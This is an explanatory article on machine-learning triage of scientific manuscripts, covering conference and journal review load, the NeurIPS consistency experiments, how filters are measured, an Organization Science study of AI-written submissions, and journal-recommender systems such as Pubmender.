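# Machine learning triage of scientific manuscripts and its effects on research gatekeeping

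## How papers are selected for publication and what automated triage does

Scientific journals and conferences receive far more manuscripts than they publish. They choose among them mainly by peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a paper and advise on whether to accept it. Triage is the earlier step of deciding whether each new submission should get reviewers' time. Editors have long done this by hand. Automated triage gives part of the work to machine learning, software that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Many newer systems are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can read a paper and respond with text or a score.

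Such software predicts which venue (a journal or conference) suits a manuscript, screens submissions for editors, and writes reviews or helps people write them. Only the screening is triage in the strict sense, but venue prediction influences which editors receive a paper, and a machine-written review also acts as a filter once someone sets a cut-off for its score.

The pressure to automate comes from a shortage of qualified readers. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, rose 68% in a year, from 11,603 to 19,525 for the 2026 meeting, while the number of reviewers rose 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674 (ICLR, 2026). A year later, reviewers had 40,458 papers to read, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026). Journals, including the management journal Organization Science, are under the same pressure.

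### From submission to decision

Authors choose where to submit a manuscript. Venues commonly forbid sending the same paper to two places at once, so a poor choice can delay publication by months. *Tenure Under Pressure* (Jiang, 2025), a simulation of publishing in business schools, models how authors usually choose. They start with a top journal and try one tier lower if its reviewers reject the paper. If the editor declines it without review, the authors take that as a sign of poor fit and try another journal in the same tier. Venue-prediction tools are meant to shorten this process.

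The paper then goes to an editor or, at a conference, to the program chairs, who run the selection. They can desk-reject it, which means declining it without sending it to reviewers. Editors' attention is scarce at this step. Jiang says they go by the title, the abstract, the cover letter and perhaps a quick scan of the introduction and methods, and puts the usual share of desk rejections at 40 to 70% of decisions in many business and management journals, and often higher at the most prestigious ones. Rates outside business can be just as high. *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (Reiter, 2026) describes the practice at TACL, a computational linguistics journal that Reiter helps edit. In some months TACL desk-rejects two thirds of submissions, and an editor spends 10 to 15 minutes on a paper before judging its content too weak. Conferences traditionally leave merit to the reviewers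 and desk-reject far fewer papers. ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers in 2026, about 4%, which was high for that conference.

If the paper passes screening, it goes to reviewers, typically three or more at a machine-learning conference. Software helps match papers with reviewers who know the topic, and the conference NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) relied on it more heavily in 2025. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs could no longer assume that everyone who bid to review particular papers was acting in good faith. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that reviewers are unpaid and that many are graduate students or junior researchers. Their expertise is the scarcest resource in the process. Jiang cites surveys in which researchers decline more than half of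 the invitations to review. Conferences have responded by requiring authors to review in return, but about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee.

Reviewers advise the journal editor or conference chairs, who make the decision. A journal editor may accept a paper, reject it, or ask for a revision and another round of review. At a large conference, the area chair, a senior member of the committee, weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across area chairs, and the program chairs make the final decision. Decisions do not simply follow the reviewers' scores. At NeurIPS in 2025, some area chairs argued for papers their reviewers disliked and often succeeded, while others found serious problems that reviewers had missed, and highly rated papers were rejected. The program chairs manually checked many of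 the decisions that did not match the scores, but lacked the time to check them all.

### Checks of form and judgements of merit

Using software to check a manuscript's form is fairly uncontroversial. It can detect text copied from another paper, a missing statement on ethics or data, or references that don't exist. Editors can catch the software's mistakes because they can look up the correct answer.

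Catching fabricated references still takes work. For ICLR's 2026 meeting, the chairs used a system that extracted every reference from a submission and searched for it in several bibliographic databases and on the web (ICLR, 2026). It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. Papers with confirmed fabrications were rejected, but their authors could appeal.

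Merit is harder to judge. In explaining its 2027 rules, ICLR divides merit into correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance, which it calls entirely subjective. A desk editor with 15 minutes can't judge either with much confidence. Some desk decisions don't depend on merit. Under the 2027 rules, ICLR randomly removes papers from authors who exceed their quota.

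Reiter's grounds for desk rejection range from form to merit. Wrong format and invented citations are matters of form, weak content is a judgement of merit, and an unsuitable topic, unclear writing and suspected LLM authorship lie in between. At TACL, a second editor must check rejections on any ground except format. Reiter worries most about rejections for weak content, because interdisciplinary papers and radically different approaches are more likely to be rejected on this ground than incremental papers, and may be more useful.

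Software's success at finding fake references gives little reason to trust it to judge whether an idea is important. Some proposals would still use AI for more than checking form. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a plan for reorganising conference review, includes an optional AI gate that would turn back papers not yet ready for reviewers.

### Measuring a filter

The usual test of such a gate is to compare its output with human committees' decisions. Suppose a venue receives ten papers and full review would accept three. A model scores each paper, and the table lists them from highest score to lowest.

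| Rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | accept | reject | accept | reject | reject | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The base rate is the share of all submissions that have a given outcome. Here the base rate of rejection is 70%, so a program that rejected every submission would match the reviewers' decisions 70% of the time.

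A false rejection is a paper that a filter turns away but full review would have accepted. Suppose a venue receives ten papers, three of them worth accepting, and the filter ranks the lowest of those three sixth. Dropping the bottom four papers saves 40% of the reviewing and causes no false rejections. Dropping the bottom five loses the paper at rank 6. That one false rejection is a tenth of all submissions, a fifth of the papers turned away and a third of the papers worth accepting, and anyone reporting on the filter could truthfully quote any of these fractions.

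AUROC measures the whole ranking without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a score ranks a random accepted paper above a random rejected one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Three accepted and seven rejected papers make 21 pairs. The accepted papers at ranks 1, 3 and 6 are above seven, six and four rejected papers, respectively. The ranking is therefore correct for 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Rejecting every paper agrees with 70% of the decisions but has an AUROC of only 0.5, because it gives all papers the same score.

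All of these measures treat the committee's decision as the truth. NeurIPS has twice tested how far that is safe.

### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees judge each one. They divided the reviewers randomly and the area chairs by hand, to keep expertise on both sides, and accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the full analysis. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). They assigned each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, split them at random between two copies of the paper, and did not tell them about the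 second copy.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both rejected, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Split expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | about 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

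Roughly half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its selection again. Human committees did better than chance, but not by much.

In 2021 the two committees agreed on 77.0% of papers. Because most papers were rejected, a rule that rejected every paper would have agreed with a committee 77.3% of the time. By raw agreement, a second panel of experts did no better than that rule, which is a good reason to distrust any filter whose makers quote only its accuracy.

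Some of the splits were not real disputes. Area chairs could mark decisions they would not mind seeing moved up or down, and if those count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45% and conceded that the other had been right in 7%. In some cases one committee had found a wrong proof or close prior work that the other missed. Submitting authors also disturbed the experiment a little, because for 50 papers they replied to reviewers only on the copy with the better scores.

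Much of the noise in review scores seems to be difference of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of f, the quality that all reviewers of a paper see in common, b, the generosity of the particular reviewer, and e, that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so once the chairs correct for generosity, about half of the remaining variation is opinion that other reviewers do not share. More reviewers per paper would reduce this noise, with diminishing returns. Even co-authors, asked in 2021 to rank their own joint papers, disagreed about a third of the time.

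Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become noisier since 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. Noise may have increased since that study, at least elsewhere. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* finds that it rose at ICLR from 2023 to 2025.

### Weak papers and strong ones

A high rejection rate alone can make committees appear to agree better about which papers are weak than about which are strong, as they do in the last two rows of the table. If two committees each rejected 77% of papers at random, the second would reject 77% of the papers the first accepted and accept 23% of those it rejected. Both observed figures for 2021 are about 35% lower than these random rates.

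Better evidence comes from moving the bar. Suppose NeurIPS had accepted only the papers recommended for a talk or a "spotlight", its marks of distinction. The two committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three, a mere 8% improvement on chance. With the bar low enough to admit about a third of submissions, the improvement was 35%. (Chairs also pick talks for their broad interest, so the top choices may be more subjective for that reason alone.)

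Citation data also support this. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found essentially no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the accepted papers (0.05), and a weak one among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). Accepted papers probably span a narrower range of scores, which would shrink the first correlation somewhat, and citations are a crude measure of worth. Still, they conclude that the 2014 process identified poor papers well but was bad at recognizing good ones.

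This favours triage that removes only clearly weak papers, because people agree most about those. They agree very little about which papers are best, so a filter meant to select the best has little agreement to learn from. Even a filter for weak papers could remove one that would become highly cited. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later received more citations than all but two of the papers the conference accepted.

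### Gatekeeping and past decisions

Gatekeeping means deciding which research enters the recognized literature, and on what grounds. ICLR notes that acceptance makes a finding more credible to people who cannot judge the research themselves, and that institutions consider it when awarding jobs, tenure and grants.

A filter can closely match past decisions and still select papers badly. Cortes and Lawrence write that "consistency does not imply correctness" and give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would agree perfectly but judge papers wrongly, and a model trained on their decisions would predict them very accurately. Real committees have subtler habits, such as the wariness of unusual work that Reiter describes, and a model can reproduce those just as faithfully. Past decisions also don't show how desk-rejected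 papers would have fared in review, a problem known as selective labels.

Cortes and Lawrence suggest that if errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because no type of paper is then rejected every time. Since human reviewers are inconsistent, a paper that one committee misjudges can still be accepted by another, as long as the second doesn't make the same mistake. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 and found that 427 of those had appeared at other venues.

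## Organization Science: AI-written submissions and the pressure to filter

Many business schools count papers in Organization Science when they decide on tenure, so academics who need publications have a strong reason to submit there. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), written by four of the journal's editors working as its AI task force, analyzes 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. The data include rejected papers, so the editors could separate what authors wrote from what editors selected, which studies of published articles cannot do. They report that submissions rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and that heavily AI-written papers fared badly when editors screened them before peer review.

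### How the editors measured AI use and writing quality

Gartenberg and colleagues ran each submission's abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector trained to tell human text from AI text. It scores each stretch of about 400 words from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). An abstract usually fits into one stretch, in which case its score combines the estimated likelihood that the author used AI with the estimated share of AI text, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that AI wrote half the abstract. The editors also scored the full text of 230 manuscripts. Papers with higher-scoring abstracts tended to have higher full-text scores, but individual papers varied a lot.

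Their main measure of writing quality was Flesch Reading Ease, a formula in which a higher score means easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The average abstract's score changed little from 2013 to 2022, then fell. In January 2026 it was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. Abstracts with high AI scores were harder to read and had more jargon and more nouns like "operationalization". They also had less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail, all of which the editors count as better writing.

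### What happened to AI-written papers

The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. The last two rows are calculated from the editors' counts.

| AI score of abstract | Under 15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk-rejected | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Sent to review | 1,550 | 471 | 310 | 144 |
| Invited to revise | 329 | 101 | 40 | 15 |
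| Reviewed, but no outcome recorded | 6% | 12% | 15% | 32% |
| Rejected, among reviewed papers with an outcome | 77% | 76% | 85% | 85% |

Gartenberg and colleagues write that desk rejection was nearly 30 percentage points higher for papers scoring above 30%, but that gap applies only to the top band. Across all papers, the desk rejection rate was 62% above that score and 43% below it, a gap of 19 points. Their rates of rejection after review, 58% for the top band and 73% for the lowest, misleadingly make reviewers look more lenient toward AI-written papers, because a third of the reviewed papers in the top band had no outcome yet.

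If the journal had rejected every paper scoring above 30% on the detector, its editors would have had a quarter fewer submissions to read and its reviewers 18% fewer papers. It would also have lost 55 (11%) of the 485 papers it invited authors to revise, which is only modestly better than rejecting papers at random. The editors oppose automatic rejection based on a detector's score, which they call premature and easy to game. They would use the score to flag papers for a closer look.

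### Did AI cause the rise?

The 42% figure compares the period from January 2022 to November 2023 with the period from January 2024 to November 2025. Authors already had ChatGPT for the last year of the earlier period. If ChatGPT was already increasing submissions then, the real rise is larger than 42%.

The study's lack of a comparison journal is a harder problem. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites increases in 2025 of about 20% at Elsevier and more than 30% at Springer Nature, so the cause is probably not specific to Organization Science. But these figures don't separate the effect of AI from anything else that affected all journals.

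Gartenberg and colleagues attribute the growth in submissions to AI because submissions with little AI text fell while those with more AI text rose. But an author who would have submitted anyway and now drafts with AI moves a paper from the first group to the second without adding to the total.

Their comparison between schools is better evidence. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their papers in 24 journals, including Organization Science. The editors identified 48 schools that then published more in those journals, and matched each with a school that had a similar earlier record but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions from the responsive schools rose by 0.10 per school more than those from the matched schools, or about 58 extra papers a year across the group. All the extra papers had AI scores above 15%. When schools in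 mainland China and Hong Kong were excluded, the effect fell to 0.07, and for the top AI band it was no longer statistically significant. This supports the view that AI and pressure to publish together produce more papers, though the editors call their measure of pressure noisy.

### What a high AI score measures

Detector error is unlikely to explain the overall trends. In an independent test, Pangram flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human-written texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag at most about seven of the 6,957 abstracts. Older detectors often flagged non-native English, but Gartenberg and colleagues found that nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT scored low, wherever their authors worked. Pangram is more likely to miss AI text than to flag human text, especially when the AI text comes from newer models, and this would make the editors' estimates of AI use too low.

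The score also depends on how much authors revise AI output. The editors used AI to outline sections and find phrasing for their own article, then revised it extensively, and it scored 8.8%. Authors who use AI a lot but rewrite its output can therefore score in the lowest band. Those in the top band left the output mostly unchanged, so a high score may partly reflect carelessness.

The link between AI use and desk rejection may also reflect who the authors are. With readability held constant, going from an AI score of 0 to 1 was associated with a 27-point higher chance of desk rejection. That fell to 19 points once the editors accounted for teams based entirely outside six English-speaking countries. Those teams' desk-rejection rate was 32 points higher than that of other teams, a larger gap than the one associated with AI. When the editors compared papers by the same author, the association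 with AI was no longer significant.

*In defense of more and better AI* (Thiel, 2026) argues that this last result, which the editors put in an endnote, should have been a headline. Thiel concludes that the rejections are entirely explained by who uses AI heavily. That goes too far, since only authors who submitted more than once can contribute to the comparison, and a non-significant effect need not be zero. But the editors concede that they can't separate the effect of AI from that of weaker papers, or from editors' bias about who wrote them. They think it unlikely that editors recognized the AI text, but they did not test this.

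### Technical prose and non-native authors

Flesch Reading Ease doesn't measure meaning. "Organization" has five syllables, so a precise abstract about organizations loses points for its subject. Thiel calls the score a measure of Anglo-American taste and notes that scholars trained in German or French traditions may write dense prose that contains good ideas. She is right that the score can't show whether the research got worse. The desk-rejection result depends much less on the score, because one standard deviation of readability changed the chance of desk rejection by only two or three percentage points.

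Language is a bigger problem for filtering by AI score. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a theoretical study of peer review, cites growth in AI-assisted writing from 2021 to 2024 of about 400% in non-English-speaking countries and 183% in English-speaking ones. Such a filter would probably do the most harm to authors whom editors already reject more often. Gartenberg and colleagues found no sign that AI helped these authors at desk review. Their data can't show how much of the 32-point gap comes from paper quality, topic or prejudice.

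### AI in the reviews

By early 2026, more than 30% of the journal's reviews showed some AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues counted words associated with theory, contribution, clarity, data and empirical methods to see what reviewers discussed. They compared reviews of the same paper and adjusted for each reviewer's habits. Fully AI-written reviews emphasized theory more than human reviews did (by 0.25 standard deviations) and data less (by 0.28). Emphasis on the other three topics did not differ significantly.

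The 118 reviews with AI scores above 70% also covered a narrower range of topics than reviews with no detected AI, even when the editors compared them with a random sample of 118 from the second group. Reviews at ICLR have become more alike too. Word counts are a crude guide, though, since a reviewer can expose a fatal flaw in the data in one sentence.

AI use in reviews had no detectable effect on whether a paper was rejected, but in the simplest analysis the estimate is compatible with anything from a 9-percentage-point fall in the rejection rate to a 15-point rise. The editors suspect that they and their colleagues ignored the reviews that used AI. Thiel takes the result as a mild argument for official AI reviewing, because uncontrolled use seems to have done no harm, but the estimate is too imprecise to support her.

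### The volume loop

The growth in submissions could feed on itself:

1. AI makes papers cheaper to write, so authors submit more of them.
2. The supply of reviewers grows more slowly. Editors reject more papers at the desk, and rely on busier or less suitable reviewers for the rest.
3. Authors find decisions harsher and harder to predict. They send rejected papers to other journals and try their luck with papers they would once have held back.
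4. These submissions add to the load, and editors tighten the desk again.

Jessica (2026) reports in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that the time the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research took to receive 500 submissions fell from about 60 days to 19.

At the second step, Organization Science raised its deputy editors from six to eleven and its senior editors from about 30 to 60, but some deputies still handle over 250 manuscripts a year. Their job is also getting harder. Achim cites evidence that sophisticated writing, a good sign in human-written manuscripts, is associated with a lower chance of publication in AI-assisted ones. Overloaded editors may rely on reputation instead. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who trust authors with high reputations, check those in the middle and ignore those with low reputations, which at a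 journal means desk-rejecting their papers.

The third step is the least certain. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models it mathematically. Authors in the model have a rough idea of how good their paper is, and submit it if the chance of acceptance times the reward, v, exceeds the cost of submitting, c. They therefore submit any paper whose chance of acceptance is above c/v. If publication is worth five times the cost, that threshold is 20%. Noisier reviewing gives weak papers better odds, so authors submit more of them, and the extra load makes reviewing noisier still.

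In this model, inaccuracy attracts submissions, but rejection by itself doesn't. In the single-journal cases that Bergstrom and Gross worked through, desk rejection left authors, readers and reviewers better off, and the benefit grew with the editor's accuracy. Competition between journals complicates this, because a rejected author can try another journal. The model takes the supply of papers as given, so it leaves out authors who write more because writing now takes less effort.

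An accurate filter could therefore slow the loop, while a noisy one could speed it up. Even a good filter may not keep up with the extra submissions. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) derives that AI shortens review only if it frees more reviewing capacity than those submissions take up.

### Tenure Under Pressure: a simulation

The *Tenure Under Pressure* simulation by Jiang shows how severe the second step could become. All its results are hypothetical. It follows 30,000 business academics, each writing about two papers a year, who submit to 100 journals in three tiers over six years. If new papers multiply by a factor L, editors raise the desk-rejection rate from its starting value p to

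1 − (1 − p)/L

in order to send the same number of papers to review. A journal that desk-rejects half its submissions would have to reject 65% after a 42% rise. Jiang tried much larger increases:

| New papers, relative to the start (L) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection, top tier | 70% | 85% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Desk rejection, bottom tier | 30% | 65% | 77% | 86% | 93% |
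| Accepted papers per academic in six years | 4.55 | 3.54 | 2.79 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Accepted in the top tier | 1.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Jiang's results depend mostly on three assumptions: reviewing capacity doesn't grow, most academics never change their output, and papers don't differ in quality. Every paper in a tier has the same chance of acceptance, so when a tenth of academics in the model use AI to write 20 papers a year, they publish ten times as much as their colleagues (35.3 papers against 3.5). At Organization Science, heavily AI-written papers did much worse than others, so real adopters should gain far less.

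The simulation covers only part of the loop, because simulated authors immediately resubmit rejected papers but never respond by writing more. Resubmission alone creates a lot of work. With 1.9 times as many papers in the early-adopter scenario, desk rejections rise 3.6-fold. Because L doesn't count resubmissions, more papers get through to review than the formula is meant to allow. Accepted papers rise by 48% in that scenario, although Jiang lists fixed acceptance capacity among the assumptions. If journals held acceptances constant, the academics who don't use AI would do even worse than they do in the table.

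### Caps and fees

*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists several venues that now limit submissions. In October 2026 the preprint repository arXiv capped submitters at two papers a month, after its monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years to 40,363. From 2027 the Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory will allow each author three submissions a year, at most two of which may end in desk rejection. California Management Review introduced fees because its caps were not enough. *More Versus Better, Part III*, from the Organization Science AI Task Force, also raises caps and fees as options, alongside detectors that help editors decide which papers need a closer look.

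A cap on submissions makes authors do some of the triage. Lawford considers an author with M drafts, whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, who may submit only K of them and chooses the best. The submitted papers then have an average quality of 1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1)). With a cap of two, an author who goes from four drafts to ten raises that average from 0.70 to 0.86, and the journal still gets two papers. Without a cap, it would get all ten, with an average of 0.5.

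This depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best. They are poor judges of their absolute chances. In a survey of a large computer science conference that Lawford cites, the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance when the real rate was about 25%. Authors seem to be better at ranking their own papers. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), their rankings predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

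## Pubmender and other journal finders: predicting where a paper will appear

Journal finders suggest where authors could submit a manuscript, and they were in use before LLMs became common. An author typically pastes in an abstract and gets back a short list of journals that have published similar work.

*The Deep Learning–Based Recommender System “Pubmender” for Choosing a Biomedical Publication Venue* (Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a journal finder for biomedical papers that is a good example of the older systems. Its developers started with about 1.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive. They dropped papers with a missing or very short abstract, and journals with fewer than 100 papers. That left 880,165 abstracts, published in 1,130 journals between January 2007 and April 2017.

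### From abstract to shortlist

Pubmender processes an abstract in four steps:

1. It replaces each word with a list of 200 numbers. An earlier program, word2vec, derived these lists from biomedical text, giving similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. Pubmender uses at most 350 words, so an abstract becomes a grid of 350 × 200 = 70,000 numbers, with zeros filling any gap.
2. A neural network slides small pattern detectors along the grid. The first layer has 256 detectors, each covering three neighbouring words. Two more layers combine their output into patterns over longer stretches of text.
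3. The last layers turn these patterns into a score, z, for each journal. A formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities.
4. The author sees the journals with the highest probabilities.

The softmax formula is:

probability of a journal = e^z / (sum of e^z over all journals)

If there were only three journals, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability it assigns to the journal that published each paper.

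### What the 87% measures

Kousha and Thelwall (2022), in *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment*, a review for the UK's higher education funding bodies, mistakenly give Pubmender's accuracy as 87%. That figure is its relative improvement over an older system built on Microsoft Academic Search. Pubmender's ten suggestions included the right journal for 86% of papers, against 46% for the older system, but its first suggestion was right only half the time. The two systems' results also aren't directly comparable, because the older system's developers had tested it on other papers and only 300 venues.

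*Publication venue recommendation using profiles based on clustering* (De Campos, Fernández-Luna and Huete, 2024) uses a search engine instead of a neural network. The system sorts biomedical papers from 1,002 journals into topics. For each journal, it merges the papers on each topic into one long document, called a profile. The search engine treats a new paper's title, abstract and keywords as a query, and ranks journals by how well their profiles match it. The table shows how often each system's suggestions included the journal that published the paper.

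| | First suggestion | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmender, papers from 2007–2016 | 50% | 78% | 86% |
| Pubmender, papers from 2017 | 39% | 68% | 76% |
| Venue profiles, text only | 25% | 57% | 71% |
| Venue profiles, authors only | 17% | 41% | 51% |
| Venue profiles, text and authors | 27% | 60% | 74% |

Pubmender's best results come from a random tenth of the 2007–2016 papers, so it had trained on other papers from the same years. The 2017 test is closer to real use, since a finder always has to work on papers newer than its training data. (It was also a little unfair, because some of the 2017 papers came from journals that Pubmender had never seen and so could not suggest.)

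The gap between the two systems doesn't show that neural networks are better, because De Campos and colleagues left out PLOS ONE, a very large general journal that published 18% of Pubmender's 2007–2016 papers. A program that always suggested PLOS ONE would have been right for 18% of those papers. Simple methods can do as well as neural networks when data are limited. In *Towards Explainable Scientific Venue Recommendations*, Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika (2021) used a basic statistical classifier on word counts, weighted towards rarer words. On 78 AI venues, its first suggestion was right 51% of the time, against 50% for a neural network. On a medical collection twelve times as large, the neural network was right 66% of the time, against 59% for the classifier.

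Pubmender was also much more accurate for large journals than for small ones. Its first suggestion was right for 66% of papers from the largest journals but only 27% of papers from the smallest, those with 100 to 400 papers. These small journals made up about two thirds of the 1,130 journals. If every journal counts equally, the success rate of the first suggestion falls from 50% to 32%.

### What the authors' names add

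De Campos and colleagues also built profiles from authors' names alone. Without using a word of the paper's text, the system put the right journal in its top ten half the time, because researchers tend to keep publishing in the same few places. They then combined the two rankings:

combined score = λ × text score + (1 − λ) × author score

Each score is divided by its highest value for that paper, so both have a maximum of 1. Results were best with λ around 0.65 to 0.75, which gives most of the weight to the text. Adding the authors raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

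Only authors with a publication record benefit from that small average gain. If nobody on a team has published in any of the journals, the author score is zero for every journal and the ranking is the same as with text alone. De Campos and colleagues list inexperienced researchers, and experienced ones who are changing fields, among those who find it hardest to choose a venue. Using author names doesn't help the first group and could steer the second toward journals in their old field.

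Two teams with identical abstracts could therefore get different suggestions. This is fairly harmless in a tool that only advises authors. But if a journal has favoured familiar names in the past, an editor who used the same model to screen papers could repeat the favouritism.

### Predicting prestige

Authors also care about a journal's prestige, which Macri and colleagues (2023) tried to predict in *Evaluating the Ability of Open-Source Artificial Intelligence to Predict Accepting-Journal Impact Factor*. They collected 10,813 articles in ophthalmology, radiology and neurology from 382 journals, and divided the journals into thirds by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They trained three models to predict which third an article's journal belonged to. The best was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which was right for 75.0%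 of the test articles. Logistic regression, the simplest method, was right for 65.4%.

Macri and colleagues don't report what share of the articles came from each third, so it is unclear how much better this accuracy is than guessing. The thirds contain similar numbers of journals, but not necessarily of articles. The accuracy is far above the 33% expected from guessing if the articles were evenly split, but if journals in the top third published half of them, always guessing "top third" would be right half the time.

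The input included the title, the authors' names and PubMed's subject headings as well as the abstract. A new manuscript wouldn't have those headings, because PubMed adds them when it indexes an article. Articles were also split randomly into training and test sets, so the same journals appeared in both. A model could have predicted a journal's rank by recognizing its usual topics and style, without detecting anything about the quality of the research. Testing on journals absent from the training data would help show whether a model was recognizing journals or detecting quality.

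So wording probably carries some information about prestige, but how much of that concerns merit is unclear. Topic alone could explain a lot, if high-impact journals prefer certain diseases or methods. Macri and colleagues warn that their models may perpetuate existing views about which studies deserve priority, and may do worse on research that uses new terms. LLM scores also predict placement in finance journals, a result that *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) examines in detail.

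BERT's errors can be hard to interpret. It predicted that one article would appear in a top-third journal, but the article came out in the Journal of Ophthalmology, which is in the middle third. The model may have overrated the article, a better journal may have rejected it unfairly, or its authors may never have submitted it to one.

### Finders built on language models

Newer finders use LLMs, with mixed results. The highest reported accuracy is from *HetGCoT* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which combines OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a network of papers, authors and venues. The system finds connections in the network, such as two venues that share an author, and describes them in sentences with confidence scores. The LLM then predicts a venue from these sentences, the paper's content and its authors' collaborations. Its first answer was right for 92% of papers in a set with 111 venues, and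 for 84% in another with 51.

These figures are much higher than Pubmender's, but the system chose among far fewer venues and had each paper's citation count, which no author has at submission. Citation counts give some information about where a paper appeared, so accuracy is likely to be lower for new manuscripts.

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Powered Semantic Alignment Framework for Journal Recommendation*, ran a test closer to an author's situation. They gave DeepSeek-V3, an LLM with no special training for the task, each article's title, abstract and keywords, along with scope descriptions and other information for 49 journals in statistics and related fields. The journal that published the article was among the model's top three suggestions for 40% of 23,609 articles, its top five for 54% and its top ten for 70%. Ten journals picked at random would include the right one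 20% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and today's best models may do better.

Yan and colleagues match a manuscript to a journal's stated scope, while Pubmender matches it to the articles the journal has published. This difference could matter for unusual papers. A journal that has just widened its scope could benefit at once, without waiting for a finder to be retrained on its new articles. But in *Enhancing Academic Decision-Making*, a pilot study that compared LLM suggestions for 40 papers with experts' judgements, the models struggled with interdisciplinary work, niche topics and emerging fields. They did well in psychology and the exact sciences, where publishing norms are well established.

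Specialized models haven't clearly improved on the accuracy of Pubmender's first suggestion. *Quality-Aware Evaluation for Journal Recommendation* reports on models for five medical specialties, trained on nearly a million recent articles. On average, their first suggestion was right 48% of the time. In 68% of cases it was at least in the right quartile of a citation-based journal ranking, so more than a third of the apparent errors were journals of similar standing. In 7.9% of cases it was two or more quartiles too low, which could harm an author who followed the advice.

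### Why the published venue is a poor answer key

Most of these tests count a suggestion as right only if it names the journal or conference that published the paper, and the tests of prestige take that journal's rank as the right answer. But several venues may suit a paper equally well. When Schaefermeier and colleagues ran their finder on the paper that introduced BERT, it ranked EMNLP first and NAACL second, both conferences on language processing. The paper had appeared at NAACL, so EMNLP counts as a mistake, though few researchers would have called it a bad choice.

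The venue that published a paper may not have been its authors' first choice. Authors usually move down the tiers after rejections, as Jiang describes, and the published record shows only where they stopped. Where a paper ends up also depends partly on luck, as the NeurIPS experiments found, and no finder can predict luck from an abstract. A finder trained on this record learns where similar papers were published, which may be a lower tier than they could have reached.

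Papers that never got published are missing from the data. Pubmender's probabilities add up to 100% across its 1,130 journals even if the abstract is nonsense. If it gives a journal 60%, it estimates a 60% chance that the paper is in that journal, assuming one of the 1,130 has published it. An author could easily mistake this for a 60% chance of acceptance.

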